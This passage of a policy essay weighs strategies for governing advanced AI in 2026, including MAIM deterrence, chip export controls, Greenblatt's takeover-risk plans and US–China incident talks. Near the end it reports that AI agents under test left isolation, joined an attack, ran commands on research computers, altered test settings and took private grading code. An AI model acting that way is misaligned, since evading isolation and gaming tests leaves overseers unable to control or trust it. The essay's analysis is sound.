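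Amodei's version of the wait restricts how a company uses its own new model in research, which could also put the country that adopts it at a disadvantage. If the company sold access to the model during the wait, a Chinese developer who obtained access could use it for research that the American company was not allowed to do. Lawmakers could prevent this by delaying the release too, but companies would lose revenue.

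### The White House Accord

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is the closest thing to a common American rule, and Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

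Unlike the companies' own policies, this has six competitors accept the same obligation on the same date, so none of them falls behind by being the only one to pay for auditors or open its records. Regular audits could also produce the evidence Anthropic needs about its American rivals before its second commitment applies.

But the commitments are still voluntary, so a company that abandons them breaks no law. Neither deadline limits how fast a company may train more capable models. Companies will also choose and pay the people who check them, an arrangement that has caused trouble in financial auditing. The six companies are all American, so the Accord doesn't cover companies in other countries.

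Congress could make some of this compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, with a system for testing advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. The strictest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests companies already have less freedom than the word "voluntary" implies. But an administration can drop an informal practice much more easily than a law.

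### Buying time or losing the lead

Amodei argues for acting first on the grounds that good practices spread. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. The history of safety frameworks partly supports him. Eleven other companies adopted one after Anthropic did, according to GovAI, and the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Embedded evaluators seem to have spread even faster, from one company's promise to an industry-wide accord in less than a month, although pressure from the Hugging Face break-in probably helped.

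The practices that spread were mostly testing, reporting and procedure, which burden a company little compared with a pause. The pledge to pause was the demanding part, and Anthropic itself gave it up. Its recent delays have not tested whether it would accept a large loss for safety either. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the delays. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors do not seem to have expected the delays to hurt the company much.

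Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic tries to stay in front because leading gives it more influence over other companies, but that this encourages competitors to speed up as well as to copy its safeguards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A rule that froze the order of the companies would benefit the leader, which gives outsiders a reason to want a regulator in charge but does not show that slowing down is wrong.

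If Anthropic stopped alone, the lead would pass first to another American company, probably long before any Chinese one caught up. Whether that made the world less safe would depend on how careful that company was. If American legislation restrained every American company, the lead could pass to a Chinese one instead. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, which gives some support to the fear that the new leader would be less careful. But they tested the American models with safeguards switched off, and OpenAI's agents had attacked real organisations, so American companies are not obviously safer.

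In the race model described earlier, China would take advantage of an American slowdown if the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma. If they were in a stag hunt, the slowdown could persuade China to hold back too, which is why Lifland wants a pause partly as a signal. But China would have to be able to see it. China could hardly detect a 14-day wait inside one company's research department, and the company could end it without anyone outside noticing. A national limit on training, confirmed by inspectors whom China trusted, would be a much better signal, but it would require the kind of verification that these proposals were meant to avoid.

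## Plans that claim to work without a global authority

A national slowdown needs inspectors if it is to persuade China to slow down too. Four other strategies are meant to work without a world institution. A state can threaten to sabotage its rivals' most dangerous AI projects, keep its lead by denying them chips, make its own society harder to damage, or pay for faster research on controlling AI. All four can begin without a treaty, but some soon depend on other governments.

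### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a name that echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a data company. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because its owner might be able to disarm everyone else. Rivals would sabotage the project first, and a government that expected this would not try to build it.

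The threat would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider this feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily and most laboratories have lax security. They suggest that the trigger should be a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help.

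| What MAIM needs | Does it exist? |
|---|---|
| Each state can see how close the other's projects are | Partly. Satellites can find data centres but not new algorithms |
| Both understand which step would bring an attack | No. Governments have not agreed on one |
| An attack would stop the project | Doubtful. It might only delay it |
| Neither state shields its projects from attack | No |
| Each state restrains its own developers | Barely. American commitments are voluntary |

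AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on the first requirement. Counting chips would not reveal a better algorithm, and DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Spies would also have to monitor many laboratories, each with several sites. A spy who can tell how advanced a rival's model is can probably steal some of the methods behind it, so spying could speed up the race.

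Governments could often attack by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is automating its AI research. Spies would notice nine times in ten, but would raise a false alarm in one out of ten years when nothing was happening. Only about a third of their alarms would be real, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually hit a harmless project. If inspectors cut the false alarms to one in a hundred such years, 83 per cent of the alarms would be real.

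The trigger is also hard to define. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that AI takes over research gradually, so a rival could approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact thresholds. The United States, for example, has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit. But AI companies already automate part of their research every month, with no single, obvious act comparable to taking down a power grid.

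MAIM's supporters and critics also disagree about how far the nuclear comparison holds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a state considering a nuclear first strike that has a probability π of disarming its enemy. The strike costs I, and if it fails, retaliation costs D. It is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, so the enemy's ability to retaliate deters a first strike. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,020 when the chance of success is 50 per cent, and 9,100 when it is 10 per cent.

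In the paper's model of an AGI race, a state does not lower the risk of global catastrophe by waiting. The harm from a catastrophe is then the same whether or not the state waits, so it does not deter states from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to this kind of objection by arguing that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the project is complete. That is a fair answer, but it makes MAIM depend on the sabotage succeeding.

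If a project costs 1 and success is worth 50, a state that weighs only those two amounts will go ahead unless sabotage has at least a 98 per cent chance of stopping it. Past sabotage has been much less effective. MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about AI, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. RAND researchers raise a similar objection, that a state loses the same thing whether it gives up its project or has it attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and respond that delay is useful in itself, and that a rival which kept going would reveal its intentions and have to spend heavily on protection.

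That protection could undermine the scheme. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that look like escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they limited their missile defences, but they did so by treaty, and the United States left that treaty in 2002. In a later RAND publication, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) give nearly the opposite advice to *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposing to discourage conflict by making the AI industry resilient.

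In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also count unclear red lines, limited visibility and doubtful effectiveness among MAIM's weaknesses. Most of the remedies are familiar from arms control: talks about red lines, inspection and mutual restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, writing that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties but that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". They hope MAIM will hold for some years until states can move to something easier to verify.

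Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue that threats of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspectors. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspectors to know when to make the threat. Spies can provide some of that information, so the argument is not completely circular, but a threat based on poor information is a weak basis for demanding inspections. MAIM can therefore start without a global authority, but to be safe it needs much of what an informal arms-control agreement would provide.

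### Keeping a lead by controlling chips

The United States can try to limit a rival's supply of chips instead of threatening its data centres. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. That claim is more effective when other governments enforce it, because most of the supply chain is abroad.

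| Place | What it supplies | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing chips | Has kept the most advanced machines from China; has required licences for the next best since September 2023 |
| Japan | Other chip-making equipment | Has required licences for 23 types since July 2023 |
| Taiwan | Most advanced chips, from TSMC | Put the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC on its own control list in 2025 |
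| South Korea | Much of the special memory in AI chips | Its companies come under American rules of December 2024 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | Resale and data centres | Singapore has prosecuted suspected fraud; Malaysia has required permits to re-export American AI chips since July 2025 |

The plan requires a lot of cooperation but has no treaty to support it. That cooperation is also expensive for suppliers such as ASML, which made more than a third of its 2024 sales to China.

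The main precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies kept military and dual-use technology from communist countries between 1949 and 1994. It had no treaty either. Its members, eventually 17, set the lists of restricted goods by unanimous agreement, and any of them could block another's request for an exception. They had strong reasons to comply because they depended on American protection and, in the early years, on American aid that Congress threatened to cut off.

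Even so, some companies evaded CoCom's restrictions. Between 1982 and 1984 a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers, with control systems from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. CoCom learned about it from an employee of a Japanese trading firm. American pressure had limits too. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher's government, normally a close ally, ordered British companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan gave up within months.

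CoCom probably held back Soviet computing, but it is hard to say by how much because the Soviet economy was already bad at turning inventions into products. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, would be little use against China because members cannot veto each other's sales, Russia is a member, and Taiwan is not. Today's chip controls instead rest on separate national rules, which any supplier country can loosen on its own.

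Smuggling is another weakness. On 8 December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or a twentieth of Scher and colleagues' lowest estimate for H100s smuggled into China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and rules on physical exports do not clearly prevent this.

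The US government has been inconsistent. On the same day as the Justice Department's announcement, President Trump said Nvidia could legally sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers everywhere need, and later that month both governments agreed to suspend some of their newest restrictions for a year. So the plan also depends on consistent US policy and limited Chinese retaliation.

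The lead that chip controls give the United States depends on how many chips China still gets through smuggling and rental. With algorithms improving threefold a year, that lead would shrink from two years to one if those chips raised China's training runs from a ninth of the size of American ones to a third. The measured lead is even smaller, at about seven months.

### The Manhattan Trap

Even controls that worked perfectly might not make the United States safe. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the two assumptions behind most arguments for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They then argue that a race would be extremely dangerous if both assumptions were true:

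1. A rival facing permanent defeat would have reason to attack before the project finished. Even a nuclear-armed rival might prefer a limited strike, with cyber weapons or conventional missiles, to waiting.
2. AI could give one state a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, since others could keep up with slow progress. Very fast improvement is also when developers are most likely to lose control.
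3. A system that could overpower foreign armies would give the people who controlled it enormous power at home too, which could end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war: the rival could be unaware of the stakes, the project could stay secret, or the rival could believe it might still win. Unawareness would contradict the second assumption, and a project this large would be very hard to hide. That leaves a close race, which chip controls try to prevent. A large enough lead would therefore give China more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, and such a war could destroy the factories on which the American lead depends.

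Sarah Kreps argues, in a collection with colleagues, that the greatest danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states misjudge each other, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that competition leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. The race Kreps describes also requires rivals to be open with each other, but racing gives them reasons to be secretive.

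*The Manhattan Trap* is convincing to people who accept both its assumptions. It is less convincing to someone who expects AI to spread gradually and give no country a decisive advantage, although that person also has less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

Their solution is an agreement with verification, which they think is practical because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of a secret government programme, but it doesn't describe the present well, since private companies train general models and sell access to them throughout the economy.

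### Making society harder to damage

Defences depend less on foreign governments. A hospital that can work without its computers, or a power company with offline backups, limits the harm from AI regardless of which country the AI came from. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares AI competition to both a sprint and a marathon. The marathon depends on the benefits of AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. According to RAND's summary, in some plausible scenarios even modest advantages in resilience could let a country that lost the sprint pull ahead later.

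If Jackson is right, resilience also weakens the case for racing, because coming second would be less damaging. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

The number of people who must adopt a defence depends on what it does. Offline backups protect whoever buys them, while vaccines and air filters also protect others and can stop an epidemic without covering everyone. If each infected person would normally infect three others, a vaccine that blocks transmission completely will stop the spread once two-thirds of people have received it. If each would infect ten, the share needed is 90 per cent.

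Other defences fail if they leave a single gap. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and many do so voluntarily. But a customer they turn away can go to a company that doesn't check. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies for AI safety, criticises governments for still not requiring this screening, although experts have recommended it for years. Closing the gap requires matching rules in every country with a supplier, but national laws could do this without a world body to run them.

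Resilience helps most with harms that a society can recover from. Stronger power grids would hinder an AI that escaped its makers' control, but would not reliably stop one that was better than humans at everything, including finding weaknesses in the grid.

### Faster alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and they don't need any foreign government's approval to do so. If they succeeded soon enough, loss of control would be a much smaller danger and the world would have less need for a treaty. Many companies hope to speed up the research by having AI do most of it.

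*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues that Google's safety plan of April 2025 will succeed only if eight conditions all hold. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43 per cent. In practice the conditions are related, so the true figure could be higher. The essay recommends favouring plans with several routes to success, and acknowledges that one of Google's conditions can already be met in more than one way.

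Time is the other constraint. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the world will not have enough on its present course. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Automation would speed up safety research, but also the work that makes AI more capable.

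Companies could make some safety improvements without more time or a treaty. The essay on political will cites a rating by the group SaferAI in which Anthropic scored highest among AI companies, at 35 per cent. A company that adopted every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59 per cent.

### Greenblatt's plans for different levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, has tried to plan for whatever level of political will exists. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranges from Plan A, which assumes a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown, to Plan D, which assumes roughly today's conditions, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures. Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and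 7 per cent under Plan A, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*. In 2026 he raised the Plan A figure to about 19 per cent, because 7 per cent would require a nearly ideal version of the plan.

These figures are one researcher's guesses, but they allow a rough comparison. If the world would otherwise follow Plan D, raising the chance of Plan A by 10 percentage points would cut the risk by 2.6 points, using the newer figures. Research that reduced the risk under Plan D by a tenth would cut it by 4.5 points. Campaigning for an agreement is the better choice only if it can make one much more likely, or if technical progress is harder than this example assumes.

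In Plan C, a responsible company leads its competitors by one to 12 months and is willing to use much of that lead for safety. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises how Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen would use the time. The company would keep making its AI more capable until the AI could automate safety research, then pause, and finally hand most of the work and the strategic decisions to AIs it had good reason to trust.

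A company that pauses later gets more safety research done in each month of the pause. Suppose it has a six-month lead and keeps one month in reserve. If it pauses when its AI triples the speed of safety research, the other five months provide 15 months' worth of work. If it waits until AI makes the research ten times faster, they provide 50 months' worth. But it would then be working with more dangerous AI, and human researchers might not be able to check the results that quickly.

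Greenblatt and Larsen write that the most likely outcome of Plan C is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI. The company would also still have competitors after handing the work over to AIs. The AIs would have to share a solution that is easy enough for competitors to adopt, outrace those competitors, get governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. If the solution is burdensome, careless developers will not use it voluntarily, and the company will again need a rule that binds them or the means to stop them. Plan C therefore depends on something like strong global governance unless the alignment solution turns out to be easy to adopt or the leader can stay ahead indefinitely.

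Plan A openly depends on governments. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Greenblatt helped write, action by the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* describes a near-total pause in raising AI's mental abilities from around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost everything. The scenario needs a US–China agreement by 2029, which is slightly after Kokotajlo's own median date for automated AI research, the development that the agreement is supposed to slow down.

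### What keeps its value without an agreement

| Measure | If no other country cooperates | What cooperation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Backups, vaccines, faster software repairs | Protects the country that pays for it | Fewer threats from abroad |
| Alignment research | Makes careful developers safer | Time to finish it, and use by careless developers |
| Protecting models from theft | Preserves a lead | Little |
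| DNA screening | Sends the buyer abroad | Closes the gap |
| Chip export controls | Weakens as other suppliers step in | A longer delay |
| Threats of sabotage | May delay a project, but risks war | Fewer false alarms and clearer limits |
| Leaving data centres open to attack | Exposes only the country that does it | Makes restraint mutual |

The first three measures are worth funding whatever other governments do. Verification research achieves nothing until states negotiate, but it is worth funding now because it takes years. A government that waited for an agreement before starting the research would have no way to check compliance.

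Some of the measures also conflict. MAIM depends on a rival's spies being able to see that a project is harmless, and protecting models from theft makes that harder. To protect its models and still show that the project is harmless, a government would have to admit inspectors.

Chip controls work only partly without a global authority. The United States can block sales of Nvidia's chips to China by itself, but this delays China only as long as the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea keep helping and China cannot make enough good chips of its own. Sabotage threats and deliberately vulnerable data centres work least well, because without some understanding between rivals they add danger and provide little protection. The measures that work best when a country acts alone mainly limit accidents and misuse, and none of them can stop a careless developer in another country from building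 superintelligence.

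## What exists in late 2026 and how quickly institutions can be built

To stop a careless developer in another country, governments would need an institution with some power there. No AI body has that power in late 2026. Existing and proposed bodies mostly let governments talk, compare tests or state principles.

| Body | What it does | Binding rules | Inspection | Are the US and China both in it? |
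|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Exchanges views and warnings | No | No | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | Summarises research every year | No | No | Yes, as UN members, but the US opposed it |
| UN Global Dialogue | Holds an annual meeting | No | No | Open to both |
| Council of Europe convention | Protects human rights where AI is used | Yes, for states that ratify | No, members report | The US has signed, China has not |
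| Network of government AI institutes | Compares methods of testing models | No | Only if companies agree | China is not a member |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed by China) | Would share technology and coordinate policy | None proposed | None proposed | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact (proposed by Britain) | Would set principles on human control | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

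A UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel on AI in September 2024. The General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 over American objections, about 17 months after the proposal. The panel has no powers, covers only non-military AI, and may not recommend policies.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is a binding treaty, but it exempts national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. A company could therefore train a dangerous model without the convention applying to it.

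China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Its headquarters would probably be in Shanghai. China has emphasised access to AI for developing countries rather than inspection. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants to negotiate it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but the G20 cannot bind its members, and the United States has asked it not to govern AI.

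### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that they signed nothing. The first session took place in September, as part of trade talks in New York, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US kept chip export controls, the topic Beijing most wanted to discuss, out of the talks.

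Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments agreed to set up the channel and hold a regular dialogue. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next round is in November. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public documents still did not name the channel's staff or explain what a government should do after a warning.

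It is unclear whether the November session took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech shortly before Trump's trip to Shenzhen, described a dialogue there for sharing testing methods. But the governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and on 24 November a caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as due that month. Neither government appears to have published a result. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November may have replaced the session.

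That meeting produced two general understandings. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It would also be very hard to verify, since an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program approved it.

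玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has put forward a more demanding agenda. Its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one. Setting consequences for failing to report would be a small step towards enforcement, but the commentary is not an official proposal.

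### How long inspections took

The dialogue would have to develop much further before it led to inspections. Earlier negotiators usually needed at least seven years to get from a serious proposal to the first inspections. The last column below adds the time each earlier case took to a January 2027 start.

| Regime | First serious proposal | First inspections | Years | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
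| INF Treaty | November 1981 | July 1988 | 7 | 2033 |
| IAEA, single plants | December 1953 | 1962 | 8 to 9 | 2035 |
| START I | May 1982 | March 1995 | 13 | 2039 |
| NPT | October 1958 | 1972 | 13 | 2040 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | June 1997 | 17 | 2044 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | None | 58 so far | |
| Baruch Plan | 1946 | None | Never built | |

The five that succeeded took a median of 13 years. The starting dates are debatable. The chemical treaty, for instance, took 25 years if counted from the first Soviet draft in 1972. The median also leaves out the failures, so it makes the process look faster and more reliable than it was. The Montreal Protocol took only about six years, from a Nordic proposal for worldwide limits in 1983 to the first binding limits in 1989, but it needed no inspectors.

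AI could speed up some of this by drafting text, translating and comparing proposals, but drafting was often not what took the time. Negotiators finished the chemical weapons treaty in 1992. Getting enough states to ratify it, and hiring and training inspectors for a new organisation, then took almost five years. The US and Soviet presidents signed START I in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union broke up. It took effect in December 1994, after Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory.

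Inspections have started much faster when trained inspectors already existed. New START took two years, from April 2009 to April 2011, because the United States and Russia had inspected each other under START I and could reuse much of the procedure. In 1991, international inspectors reached Iraq about six weeks after the Security Council ordered it to admit them. In 2013, inspectors arrived in Syria 17 days after the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove its chemical weapons. However, Iraq had just lost a war and Syria was threatened with American air strikes, so neither example suggests that the United States or China would open its data centres within weeks.

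New START is the most useful model for people who want a quick AI agreement. Before they agree on any limit, governments could start training inspectors and testing methods on each other's less sensitive data centres now. The AI institutes have staff who know how to test models, but checking what a data centre is computing is a different job. No institute has Chinese colleagues to practise with.

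### Agreements that took months

Three nuclear agreements show how fast governments can move after a fright.

| Agreement | Time taken | What it required | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | 8 months from the Cuban missile crisis to signature, 10 to a working line | A direct teleprinter link | Any limit on weapons |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Less than two weeks of final talks, after almost five years of earlier ones | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Underground tests |
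| Accident notification convention, 1986 | 5 months from Chernobyl to adoption, 6 to taking effect | Warnings of accidents whose radiation might cross borders | Inspection and penalties |

During the missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. The hotline fixed a problem that both governments had just experienced, without exposing any secrets. The agreement was also specific, with an annex that set out the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and the equipment at each end. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their missiles until SALT I in 1972, nine years after the hotline agreement.

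The test ban required more, but its negotiators reached agreement by dropping the hardest part, a ban on underground tests. The United States had wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to investigate possible underground tests, and the Soviet Union had offered two or three. The final treaty covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It sharply reduced fallout, but both countries kept testing underground and carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it. France and China refused to join and later tested in the atmosphere.

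Satellites can find very large data centres, so the United States and China could likewise agree to cap the construction of new ones without admitting inspectors. Companies would then put more effort into better algorithms and smaller sites, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. The cap would slow them down, though probably for a few years at most.

The Chernobyl convention is the closest match for the incident channel. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments wrote the convention within months, partly because the IAEA had already drafted guidelines. The convention lists what a warning must contain, including the time, place and nature of the accident, but nobody inspects states to check whether they have accidents to report. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, and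 it relies on members reviewing each other's reports.

These agreements came quickly because they responded to an obvious danger and required little of the states that signed them. None put foreign inspectors in a laboratory or took away a weapon that a government wanted to keep. The AI channel fits this pattern. It came faster than the hotline, about ten weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, but the governments have not yet published details like those in the 1963 annex.

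The channel is also weaker for AI incidents than for nuclear accidents. Radiation revealed the Soviet accident to other countries, but an AI that broke its makers' rules inside a laboratory might leave no trace abroad. A warning could also do harm if the other side misunderstood it. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

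### The pace of AI

AI does a growing share of AI research and is quickly getting better at it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for both. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would double eight times in the two years that New START took, though nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

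Models are worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them 92 times to choose the better of two safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models did no better than guessing when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November.

Kokotajlo and the experts whom Scher and colleagues cited have median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI taking over AI research. Anyone tempted to discount these dates as hype should look at how recent forecasts turned out. Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of them in October 2026, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*:

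- Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most.
- AI experts did better but were still too cautious.
- Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94 per cent by September.

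This is a good reason to take the earlier dates seriously, but revenue and test scores are not the same as automated research. There is also a serious argument for slower progress. Researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run, and faster thinking does not shorten the wait. If experiments take half of a project's time, AI that did everything else ten times as fast would make the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades because people and organisations are slow to adopt new technology. That argument is stronger for hospitals and factories than for AI companies, which adopt their own tools at once. Shortages of chips and electricity could also slow everyone down.

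Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance by the middle of 2033. If talks started in January 2027 and went as fast as those for New START, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that inspections would begin before automation. At the speed of the INF Treaty, the chance would be about 20 per cent. At the median speed of 13 years, inspections would begin first only if automation came much later than nearly all the forecasts above predict. A regime that began after automation could still be useful, because automated research is not yet superintelligence, but it would have to control a technology changing much faster than before.

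### Would another incident change minds?

The break-in at Hugging Face is the nearest thing so far to an AI Chernobyl, although nobody died. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's own account, quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that on 19 July five agents used other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, where they changed test settings and retrieved private grading code.

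OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and political action followed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council in September, and California sued OpenAI in November. The incident's contribution to the US-China channel is less clear, because Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks two months before it happened. It more likely influenced what the two governments talked about than whether they talked.

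A worse incident might produce a stronger response, but judging by past cases, that response might not include inspections. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, for example, reforms took six years and remained voluntary. After an AI disaster, each government might also blame the other, or decide that it needed stronger AI for its own defence.

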